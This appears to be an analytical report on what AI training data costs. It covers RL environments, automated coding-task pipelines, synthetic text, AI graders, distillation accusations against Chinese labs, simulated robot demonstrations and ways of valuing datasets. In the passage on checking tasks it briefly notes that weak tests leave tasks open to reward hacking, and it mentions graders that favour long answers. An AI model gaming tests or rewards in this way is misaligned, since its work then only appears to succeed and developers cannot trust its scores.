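A lab can reuse an environment for new tasks. If it orders another 300 tasks for its copy of Slack, it has already paid for the copy, so each new usable task costs $1,430 instead of $2,860. Repairs and updates between the two orders, assumed to cost $60,000, would raise that to about $1,710. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers must refresh environments continuously because graders become less reliable as models improve. Wing VC invests in start-ups, so it has a reason to prefer a product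 that customers have to keep buying.

Developers can also get more tasks out of a purchase by changing the names, numbers or wording in each one. 硅星人Pro reports that a lab might turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 this way. The cost per item falls by two thirds, but a model learns less from the variants than from new problems. Because developers can make these variants themselves, a supplier can't sell close copies to the same customer. Once it has covered one branch of law, for example, it has to move on to another.

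Replacement tasks are likely to cost more because they have to be harder. Foody expects labs to want tasks that would take a person 100 hours, or even 1,000. If an expert needed 100 hours to write a reliable rubric, the labour would cost $15,000 at $150 an hour, and the task would cost about $22,400 at Mercor's margin (derived). That is more than the $20,000 that the founder cited by Barber and Denain called rare. An expert who can adapt a finished project would need less time.

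### How much models can build

jxzhangjhu points out in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* that a few hundred handwritten tasks are enough to evaluate a model but far too few to train one. Developers therefore try to automate task production, and they have made the most progress with coding tasks.

Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 public repositories. It automatically selects changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing the project. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests before and after the original fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, and all the failed tests must pass after it, without any others breaking.

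Only 21,336 of the 450,000 candidate tasks remained, fewer than 5%. The low yield isn't a serious problem when each candidate is cheap. Even if each had cost $1 to process, each remaining task would have cost about $21 (derived), a tenth of the bottom of Barber and Denain's range. To train its V3.2 model, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Another system, SWE-smith, creates bugs in working programs. It uses a model to insert subtle errors, reverses old fixes, or makes mechanical changes such as swapping the two branches of an if-else statement. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes an existing test fail. This gives a developer many tasks from one repository. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their private code, which is less likely to have appeared in other models' training data.

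These pipelines depend on tests that programmers have already written, and most office work has no equivalent. Foody says that a model asked to write a rubric for its own mistakes might get half the criteria right, which is too unreliable for training. His company sells experts' time, so he has an interest in this claim, but it is plausible because a model that could reliably identify its errors would need the task less. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity, where an attacking model and a defending model can test each other, and for weak models, which can learn from tasks that a stronger model has written.

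Models can also help check tasks for faults, although OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that they flag too few. Human engineers named inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Inadequate tests let incomplete work pass, so a lab that relied on agents alone could miss many of the tasks most open to reward hacking.

Building copies of applications is mostly software engineering, which models now do well, but building them faster can lower their quality. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain in early 2026 that many vendors used AI to produce buggy website copies that were useless for training.

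Making copies cheaper would reduce the cost per usable task by a smaller percentage, because the tasks would still cost $1,000 each. If AI cut the cost of the simple website by 90%, from $20,000 to $2,000, the cost per usable task would fall by only 6%, from $1,520 to $1,440. The same percentage cut to the $300,000 copy of Slack would lower the cost per usable task by 45%, from $2,860 to $1,570.

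## Pricing model-generated and simulator-generated data

AI models can write training data themselves, and simulators can produce recordings of robots at work without using a robot. In both cases the developer pays mainly for computing. For text, the cost of a batch is:

cost = tokens wanted × cost per generated token ÷ share kept + cost of checking

If filters reject half of what a model writes, the developer has to generate two tokens for every one it keeps.

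### Rewritten pages and worked solutions

Rewriting web pages is cheap because a very small model can do it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn FineWeb pages into tables, maths problems, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 Nvidia H100 chip-hours to generate. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $29,400, or 6 cents per million tokens (derived). Denain and Wu (2026) assume rents of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which would put the cost at 4.5–9 cents per million tokens.

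Long solutions to hard problems need a stronger model. Suppose a developer wants 200,000 solutions of 20,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar number of tokens for teaching smaller models the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so if they run at 5% of their peak, a million tokens cost 82 cents (derived). The developer could instead buy answers through an API, which lets software send requests to somebody else's model. For this option, the table uses $15 per million tokens, a 2025 list price from Erdil and colleagues' example.

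R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, so a developer that kept only correct answers to problems of that difficulty would keep about 80% of the answers it generated. Checking final answers with software costs almost nothing. But a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, so the example also includes expert review of 2,000 solutions, at half an hour per solution and $150 an hour.

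| | Rewritten web pages | Solutions, rented chips | Solutions, bought through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wanted | 486 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Cost per million generated | 6 cents | 82 cents | $15 |
| Share kept | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Generation | $29,400 | $4,100 | $75,000 |
| Checking | $400 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost per million kept (derived) | 6 cents | $39 | $56 |

Checking one solution in a hundred by hand costs about 37 times as much as generating all of them on rented chips. Generation adds more to the cost when the problems are harder. If the model solved only 5% of them, the same 4 billion tokens would cost $66,000 to generate on rented chips or $1.2 million through the API.

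The price of rewriting text can vary widely with the choice of generator. REWIRE, an earlier dataset, used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 chip-hours to produce 400 billion tokens, or $1.76 per million tokens (derived). *RePro* (2025) reports rewriting 72 billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model in 727 chip-hours, including training the rewriter, which comes to $0.02 per million.

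These figures leave out trial batches. *It's All Training* (2026) counts every computing job behind SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus, and finds that the final version took 6,145 of 16,044 chip-hours, with the rest spent on development. At a similar ratio, FinePhrase would cost 16 cents per million tokens instead of 6. Even the SYNTH total excludes the fees for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote examples for training the smaller generators.

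### What rewritten text is worth

Niklaus and colleagues tested rewritten text by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Models trained on half FinePhrase tables and half high-quality web pages averaged 17.2 points across 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for models trained on DCLM, the best filtered web corpus in the comparison. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so the gap isn't due to chance.

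Part of the gain may come from putting text into the question-and-answer form that many benchmarks use. Ordinary web text still did better on tests of everyday reasoning.

The comparison also used the same number of training tokens for both sides, although only one had to pay for generation. The cheapest batch of rewritten text for these experiments took eight chip-days, or $384, while training a model of that size costs about $210 at 40% of peak speed (derived). *RePro* is fairer in this respect because it spent the whole budget for rewriting and training on ordinary web text, which was enough to train on the best 28.8 billion tokens four times. A one-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten text still did better.

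Generation takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow, because a bigger model costs more to train on each token while the rewriter can stay the same size. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that cost five times as much as repeating the original text for a model with 400 million parameters, but 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion. For the largest K2-Horizon model, training on a million tokens costs about 20 cents, so generated text at 6 cents per million would add 30%.

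Rewriting can also salvage pages that a strict filter would discard. In another test by Niklaus and colleagues, high-quality pages alone scored 11.8, and a mixture of high-quality pages and rewritten low-quality ones scored 13.0. Rewriting therefore adds useful text for far less than the $9 per million estimated earlier for unique, high-quality web text. But it doesn't add new facts to a page, although the model may introduce errors.

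### AI ratings in place of human ones

Models can also replace the people who compare or grade answers. A model might use 2,500 tokens to read a question and two answers and write a short verdict, which would cost under 4 cents at $15 per million tokens. The generalist's ranking priced earlier costs $7.50, about 200 times as much.

The cheaper rating may be less accurate. If a rater picks the better of two answers with probability *p*, and the mistakes are random, then:

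ratings needed ∝ 1 ÷ (2*p* − 1)²

If people are right 80% of the time and a model 70%, the developer needs 2.25 AI ratings to replace each human one. Those cost about 8 cents in total, a price human ratings can hardly match.

An AI grader's mistakes are often systematic. If it rates long answers too highly, a million of its ratings will contain the same bias, and the model trained on them will learn to write at length. Buying more ratings from the same grader wouldn't fix that, so developers still need some human ratings to find its errors.

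AI grading is also expensive when the attempts are long. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *How distillation is used today* that labs can't afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout RL, and that such grading is also messy.

### When models learn from themselves

A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose rare information. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model generates 10,000 new documents that mention it at exactly the same rate on average. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A model trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease, and neither would any later model in the chain. Errors also build up, because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts. Researchers call this process model collapse.

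The simplest protection is to keep original text in the mixture. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for an even mixture of tutorials and web pages. The mixture scored higher for all four formats, though by only 0.1 points for maths problems. The best share of synthetic text was 60–80%. The experiments used a single round of rewriting, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of many rounds.

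Starting each item from a different real document also helps, because a model that answers the same prompt thousands of times tends to repeat itself. Some models repeat themselves even with varied sources. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 began with the same word. Qwen 3 followed instructions more reliably than the model they chose to generate FinePhrase, but models trained on its data performed worse. Filtering for neat formatting could therefore make the data more expensive but less useful for training.

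Outside checks can prevent errors from building up. In reinforcement learning, a model learns repeatedly from its own attempts, but a test suite or an answer key adds information the model didn't have. The risk of errors building up is greatest for material such as essays, where the only available judge may be another copy of the same model.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In the AI industry, distillation now usually means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. At $15 per million tokens, a 20,000-token solution costs 30 cents. That price covers the computing for one answer and some profit, but the seller had to pay for experiments, expert rubrics and practice tasks before its model could produce the answer. A rival that trains on the answers can benefit from this work without repeating the failed experiments. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D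 compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final training runs.

The buyer can also use each answer many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

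Distillation doesn't supply everything a developer needs. Lambert says the prompts are often the hardest part to obtain, and a model doing RL has to learn from its own attempts. Smaller distilled models also lose ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters distilled from it scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation might let a lab use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

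### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes the figures. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said DeepSeek had used Claude partly as a grader for reinforcement learning.

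Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the exchanges would have cost $2.3–6 million (derived), or less if the accounts were on flat-rate subscriptions. For comparison, MiniMax reported spending $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

The dispute then spread to governments. In July, US officials alleged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model involved intellectual-property theft, but researchers quoted by Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) say there is no evidence of distillation. Within days, China made a counter-accusation (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities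 accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless. The ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

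People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that frontier outputs are useful early in training but that losing them wouldn't hamper Chinese labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent labs, because China could build its own data industry.

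Company accounts give mixed evidence on whether distillation replaces experiments. If it does, a lab that relies on distillation should spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. Denain and Wu find that pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Anthropic detected 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. That is a small dataset, so it is hard to attribute DeepSeek's progress to Claude, but Anthropic may have missed other exchanges.

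### Simulated robots and cars

Robot developers have no equivalent of the web to collect data from, so they usually pay people to operate robots by remote control and record each demonstration. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $2.42 for a 30-second demonstration, based on a figure of $290 per usable hour from a robotics company's blog.

Their alternative starts with a photograph of a scene. A coding agent reconstructs the objects and writes a program for the robot, a physics simulator runs the program with the objects in different places, and a video model makes the result look real. Writing the program costs about $9 per task, and each demonstration then costs an estimated 76.5 cents. Over 1,000 demonstrations of one task, the average cost is 77 cents each, or $93 an hour (derived). Simulation becomes cheaper than human operation at the sixth demonstration.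 The estimate excludes the cost of developing the video model.

Simulation saves even more labour than money. In *BioAgent-World* (2026), producing 2,200 accepted recordings took about 3 person-hours in simulation and 73.6 with human operators, or about 5 seconds of human time per recording compared with about 2 minutes.

The useful comparison is the cost of replacing one real demonstration:

replacement cost = price of a simulated demonstration × number worth one real demonstration

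*SIM1* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated data for training robots to fold T-shirts. Once extra real data had almost stopped helping, one real demonstration was worth about 15 simulated ones. On shirts with unfamiliar textures, it was worth about five, because the simulated data was more varied. *SimWeaver* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prices these simulated demonstrations at $0.10 each and real ones at $2.71.

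For three simpler tasks, Wang and colleagues trained a robot on either 50 real or 50 simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 56 of 90 trials after real demonstrations and 54 of 90 after simulated ones, so each simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one.

| Task | Simulated price | Number worth one real demonstration | Replacement cost (derived) | Real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
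| Placing cans, blocks and pens | $0.77 | About 1 | $0.77 | $2.42 |
| Folding T-shirts | $0.10 | About 15 | $1.50 | $2.71 |
| Folding T-shirts with unfamiliar textures | $0.10 | About 5 | $0.50 | $2.71 |

Zhou and colleagues advertise their data as 27 times cheaper than real demonstrations. But it takes more than one of their demonstrations to match a real one. After adjusting for this, their data is 1.8 times cheaper for familiar shirts and 5.4 times cheaper for unfamiliar ones.

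Mixing real and simulated data often works best. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones raised the success rate from 52% to 86%. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports the best results on one task with 99% simulated data. Raising that share to 99.9% cut the success rate from 95% to 60%, so the last few real demonstrations were worth far more than their average price.

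Simulation can also fail in ways that a price comparison does not show. Hu and colleagues' robots succeeded in 91% of real trials after training only on simulated data, but in none when the researchers left out variations that imitated the colour errors of real cameras. In *DREAM* (2026), only about a third of simulated attempts passed the filters, and the method saved time only after 73 demonstrations of one task and 168 of another. One of the two robot models tested on packing fruit succeeded 6.7% of the time after training on simulated data and 26.7% after training on human demonstrations.

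Car developers can record ordinary driving cheaply because the vehicles are on the road anyway, but dangerous events are rare. If a child runs into the road once every million miles and a test car costs $1 a mile to run, recording 100 real cases would cost $100 million. Simulating 100 five-minute scenes at the robot rate of $93 an hour would cost about $800. Even if one real case were worth 1,000 simulated ones, simulation would be more than 100 times cheaper, provided the simulated child and the other drivers behave realistically.

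### Where the spending appears in the accounts

When a developer replaces human writers with a model, part of the cost of its data moves from its data budget to its computing budget. Suppose it used to spend $10 million on expert answers, and now spends $3 million on computing to generate them and $1 million on experts to check them. Its data budget falls by 90%, to $1 million, but the total cost of the data falls by only 60%, to $4 million.

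Denain and Wu count synthetic data generation as R&D compute, so anyone who adds up vendor invoices will miss it. Generating K2-Horizon's roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens would cost about $600,000 at FinePhrase's rate, or $17.6 million at REWIRE's (derived). By comparison, pretraining the project's largest model costs about $3 million on the earlier assumptions.

Some of this computing never appears as a purchase. Lambert says the team behind Olmo 3, an open American model, used millions of chip-hours for synthetic data, using time on a government supercomputer and research credits. At $2 per chip-hour, each million chip-hours would be worth $2 million.

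Training compute is an incomplete measure of what robotics data costs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that compute figures never include robot time, operators' work or resetting the scene between attempts. If a robotics company switched from human operators to simulation, its reported compute would rise even if its total spending fell.

A full data bill would therefore include the chip-hours, API fees and trial batches used for generation. RL attempts are harder to classify because the model generates them and learns from them in the same run. Treating them as training costs, and only saved files as data costs, avoids counting the same computing twice.

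## Comparing the sources on one scale

Training data costs between 6 cents and $4 million per million tokens, depending on the source and which tokens are counted. The conversions below assume that a doctor's question and rubric total 1,000 words, and that an RL task has a 500-token instruction and 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each.

| Source | Usual unit | Price | Date | Reliability of the price | Dollars per million tokens (derived) |
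|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: computing to pretrain a model with 100 billion active parameters** | Chip-hour | $2 | 2026 | Fair: assumed rent and speed | $0.84 |
| Web pages rewritten by a small model | Chip-hour | $2 | 2026 | Good: disclosed hours, assumed rent | $0.06 |
| Bulk filtered web text | Corpus | $1.9 million | 2024 corpus | Fair: mostly assumed costs | $0.12 |
| Best web text, without duplicates | Corpus | $1.9 million | 2024 corpus | Fair: mostly assumed costs | $9 |
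| Web pages through Pay Per Crawl | Page | $0.001 minimum | November 2026 | Weak: no known buyer | $16 |
| Model-written solutions, partly checked by experts | Million tokens generated | $0.82–15 | 2025–26 | Fair: derived | $39–56 |
| Used books, bought and scanned | Book | $13 | 2026 | Weak: assumed costs | $130 |
| New York Times licence to Amazon | Year | $20–25 million | May 2025 | Fair: reported | $1,600–37,500 |
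| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books | Book | About $3,000 | 2026 | Good: disclosed, but not a licence | $30,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | Title, for three years | $5,000 | 2024 | Fair: reported, one deal | $50,000 |
| Doctor's question and rubric | Accepted item | $1,400 | 2026 | Fair: advertised pay, assumed hours | About $1 million |
| RL task, counting the instruction | Task | $200–2,000 | Early 2026 | Fair: several interviews | $400,000–4 million |
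| RL task, counting the attempts | Task | $200–2,000 | Early 2026 | Fair: several interviews | $6–63 |
| Simulated robot demonstration | Demonstration | $0.10–0.77 | 2026 | Fair: researchers' estimates | No text to count |

A reliable price can still have an unreliable conversion, as the wide range for Amazon's licence shows.

### Computing as a yardstick

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 10^11 operations for each token of pretraining. If a chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost:

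$2 × (6 × 10^11 × 10^6) ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ $0.84

Denain and Wu use the same chip rating but assume 15–35% of peak speed and rents of $1.50–3.00, which would put the cost at $0.72–3.37 (derived). The cost also grows in proportion to the model's active parameters. With a trillion, it would be $8.40, close to the price of the best web text.

At $0.84 per million tokens, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens costs $12.6 million. Buying that much text at the $30,000 per million tokens implied by the Anthropic settlement would cost $450 billion, so a developer could not pay book prices for a whole pretraining corpus. Spending another $12.6 million on HarperCollins licences would buy about 2,500 books, or 0.002% of the corpus. Scanning used books would reduce the cost to about $2 billion, but the developer would have to find 150 million different books.

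### Why price per token misleads

The table's two RL rows cover the same tasks, but their prices per token differ by a factor of more than 60,000 because a task has a few hundred tokens of instruction but can produce tens of millions of tokens of attempts.

Counting attempts creates another problem because their length varies with the model and the kind of work. Erdil and colleagues estimate that an attempt averages about 20,000 tokens on a SWE-bench Verified task and around 100,000 on frontier tasks in August 2025. With 64 attempts, the longer length cuts the price of a $1,000 task from $781 to $156 per million tokens, even though the lab pays the vendor the same amount and needs five times as much computing.

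Price per token also makes padded data look cheaper. If a vendor doubles the length of an expert's answer without adding information or raising its price, the price per token halves.

### Cost per unit of improvement

A better comparison uses what the data does for the model. The developer trains one copy of a model with a sample of the data and another copy without it, then tests both:

cost per point gained = price of the sample ÷ (score with the sample − score without it)

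Both copies should train for the same number of steps. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the sample includes gains that extra training on any data might have produced.

In this invented example, a lab tests samples from two vendors on a legal benchmark:

| Data added | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50 |
| Contract-law tasks | $40,000 | 52 |
| Tax-law tasks | $90,000 | 56 |
| Both | $130,000 | 57 |

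The contract-law tasks cost $20,000 per point and the tax-law tasks $15,000, so the more expensive sample is the better purchase.

These tests are cheap for pretraining data. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens costs about $170 under the assumptions above. RL is far more expensive to test. In Erdil and colleagues' example, computing costs $480 per task, so one run on 100 sample tasks would cost $48,000.

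The score also has to measure something the developer wants. 硅星人Pro relays rumours that some companies buy test questions to climb leaderboards. A dataset built from such questions would look very cheap per point, but a model trained on it might be no better at real work. Points on different tests aren't interchangeable, so a developer comparing legal data with coding data has to decide how much a point on each test is worth.

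### Noise and unrepresentative samples

Two training runs on the same data rarely end with the same score. If scores typically vary by half a point from run to run, the 2-point gain from the contract-law tasks could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The cost per point would then be between $12,000 and $65,000, which is too wide a range to choose between the vendors. Four runs of each kind would narrow the range to $15,000–31,000.

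The sample may also be better than the rest of the order, because a vendor can put its best experts on a trial batch and then struggle to match that quality across thousands of items. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), labs spread their work across 20–30 vendors because they don't trust any single one to maintain quality as volume grows. A buyer can reduce this risk by drawing the sample at random from finished stock and by testing later deliveries.

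Gains usually shrink as the dataset grows, so a buyer can't estimate the gain from a full order by scaling up the gain from a sample in proportion. Testing samples of two sizes gives some idea of how fast the gains shrink.

### When small models mislead

Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers test data on small ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, examined how well the results carry over. They prepared 23 pretraining datasets that differed in sources, filters and rules for removing duplicates, and completed more than 20,000 training runs. They compared the dataset rankings from models of 70–125 million parameters with those from larger models, which they tuned separately for each dataset, as a developer would before a real run.

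At ordinary settings, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The main cause was the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change after each batch. In one comparison of two versions of the same web corpus, a slightly higher learning rate reversed which version looked better.

Wang and colleagues recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual for the small models. The models then learn much less, but the rankings become more reliable, with correlations above 0.92. When each step is tiny, the result depends mainly on whether the data pushes the model in a useful direction. Larger steps add side effects that vary with the model and its settings. The largest models they tested had only about a billion parameters and saw each text once, so this is unproven for frontier models and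 repeated data.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports a more optimistic finding, that the choice of data generally affects small and large models in similar ways, even when the large model uses 175 times as much computing. It also reports cases where the small model was much too small for this to hold.

### When gains overlap

In the legal example, the contract-law sample adds 2 points on its own and the tax-law sample adds 6, but together they add only 7, because the model learns some of the same things from both. Once the lab has the tax-law tasks, the contract-law tasks add only one point, at a cost of $40,000.

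A removal test measures a dataset's contribution directly. The developer trains on everything, then trains again with that dataset left out. Removing the contract-law tasks lowers the score from 57 to 56, so they contribute one point. But if two vendors sell nearly identical data, removing either dataset changes almost nothing, and a careless buyer might cancel both contracts even though losing both datasets could lower the score.

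The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a dataset's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added it. The contract-law tasks add 2 points if they come first and 1 if they come second, for an average of 1.5. The tax-law tasks average 5.5, and the two averages add up to the full 7 points. The method is expensive because ten datasets have 1,024 possible combinations, each of which needs its own training run.

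*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method for a buyer who can see only a small preview of each dataset. It estimates the direction in which each dataset would move the model's parameters and compares that with the direction that would help on the target task. A dataset scores well if the directions match, but its score falls if it resembles another dataset on offer. Suppose the target task needs equal amounts of two skills, and two of the three datasets on offer are identical and mainly teach the first skill. Ranking the datasets separately could lead a buyer to choose both copies, whereas the overlap penalty favours one copy and the third dataset.

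To check the scores, the researchers trained a model on Danish together with each of the 56 sets of three languages that can be drawn from eight others. Their best version found four of the ten most useful sets, compared with about two expected by chance (derived), and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the real results. Without the overlap penalty, it found two. The method is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist but too inaccurate to decide a large purchase.

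In the language tests, the method performed as well as one that relied on repeated retraining, and it ran more than 100 times faster. Zeng and colleagues also used scores from a model with one billion parameters to choose data for one with 70 billion. The larger model scored 71.2% on following instructions, compared with 70.1% when they left out the overlap penalty. They used public datasets, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work when a vendor picks its own preview.

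### How developers and sellers use the results

Wang and colleagues write that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely use small models to choose pretraining data, citing Meta's Llama 3 as an example. The evidence on purchasing comes mainly from the Chinese labs mentioned earlier. Their checks on purchased data include removal tests, according to 硅星人Pro. A researcher described one team that had divided its model's abilities into more than 20 basic skills and 80–90 areas of work. The team adds data for one skill or area at a time, adjusts the proportions, and checks which abilities have improved. Such tests can show a developer which supplier's data to buy again.

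Some researchers also want to base prices on measured gains. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes pricing each dataset by how much it contributes to a model's performance, and *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) would estimate that contribution with a small test model. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) objects that paying sellers directly according to removal tests or Shapley values gives them a reason to misreport their costs. Measured gains are therefore more useful for limiting what a buyer offers than for setting the price.

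### Repeating data instead of buying more

A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text again. Each extra pass, or epoch, uses as much computing as training on the same amount of new text but adds no data cost.

The usual rule of thumb is four passes. It comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models. They measured loss, the error a model makes when predicting text it hasn't seen. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula to their results:

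useful tokens = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R ÷ 15))

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of passes after the first. Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. Further repetition never raises this multiple above about 16.

Later work found that too much repetition can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't allow for. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, it is proportional to:

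extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

The penalty is therefore largest for a large model trained on little text, because such a model can memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero, cut the penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) combined strong weight decay with averaging the predictions of several models. It estimates that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. That estimate comes from tests on just 200 million tokens and assumes unlimited computing power.

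Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87–1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four to five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Replaying one section of the data several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

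These values imply a limit on what fresh text is worth. If a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, the developer has to process two repeated tokens to get the benefit of one fresh token, so buying fresh text saves one token's worth of computing. In general:

highest price worth paying = computing cost × (1 ÷ value of a repeated token − 1)

If computing costs 84 cents per million tokens, fresh text is worth at most 13 cents per million as a replacement for a second pass, about the price of bulk web text. Fresh text is worth 84 cents per million once the average value of repeats has fallen to half that of fresh text. Bryant (2026) likewise finds in *Practical Scaling Laws* that expensive data favours smaller corpora and more passes. A developer would pay $50,000 per million tokens for books only if it wanted something that repetition can't supply, such as facts missing from its corpus,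 or if further passes would do harm.

Expensive text can also be repeated more when it makes up a small part of the training mixture. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 experiments at Apple for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* and found that a scarce corpus mixed with fresh web text could be useful for 15–20 passes. Spread over that many passes, the HarperCollins rate would fall to $2,500–3,300 per million training tokens (derived).

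Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also used mixtures but found that fewer passes were best, about five for mathematics and fewer still for code, Wikipedia and medical text. They tried no more than seven passes, but the loss on mathematics was already rising by then. The best number of passes rose slightly with model size when the training data grew in proportion, but in Chai and Xiong's tests with a fixed amount of unique text, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

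Four passes is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a developer should test each source separately. Some developers still use four passes for large corpora. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes training two models on four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in all.

A developer can also loosen its filter to get more text. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the top 1% of a web corpus with training on the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%, because training had repeated the top 1% too many times.

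## Finding the data share of a training budget

Unit prices don't show how much of a developer's money goes on data, because outsiders seldom know how many tasks, expert hours or licences it buys. They can estimate the total from the accounts of companies that buy data or of companies that sell it. They then divide it by a budget:

data share = spending on data ÷ stated budget

The training budget might mean the cost of the final training run, all R&D compute, all R&D including salaries, or everything the company spends. The same data bill can be large compared with the cost of the final run but trivial compared with the company's total spending.

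### Buyers' accounts

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI used those accounts to divide each company's expenses into computing, staff and everything else.

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
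| Computing to serve customers | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Unassigned | $86 million | $48 million |
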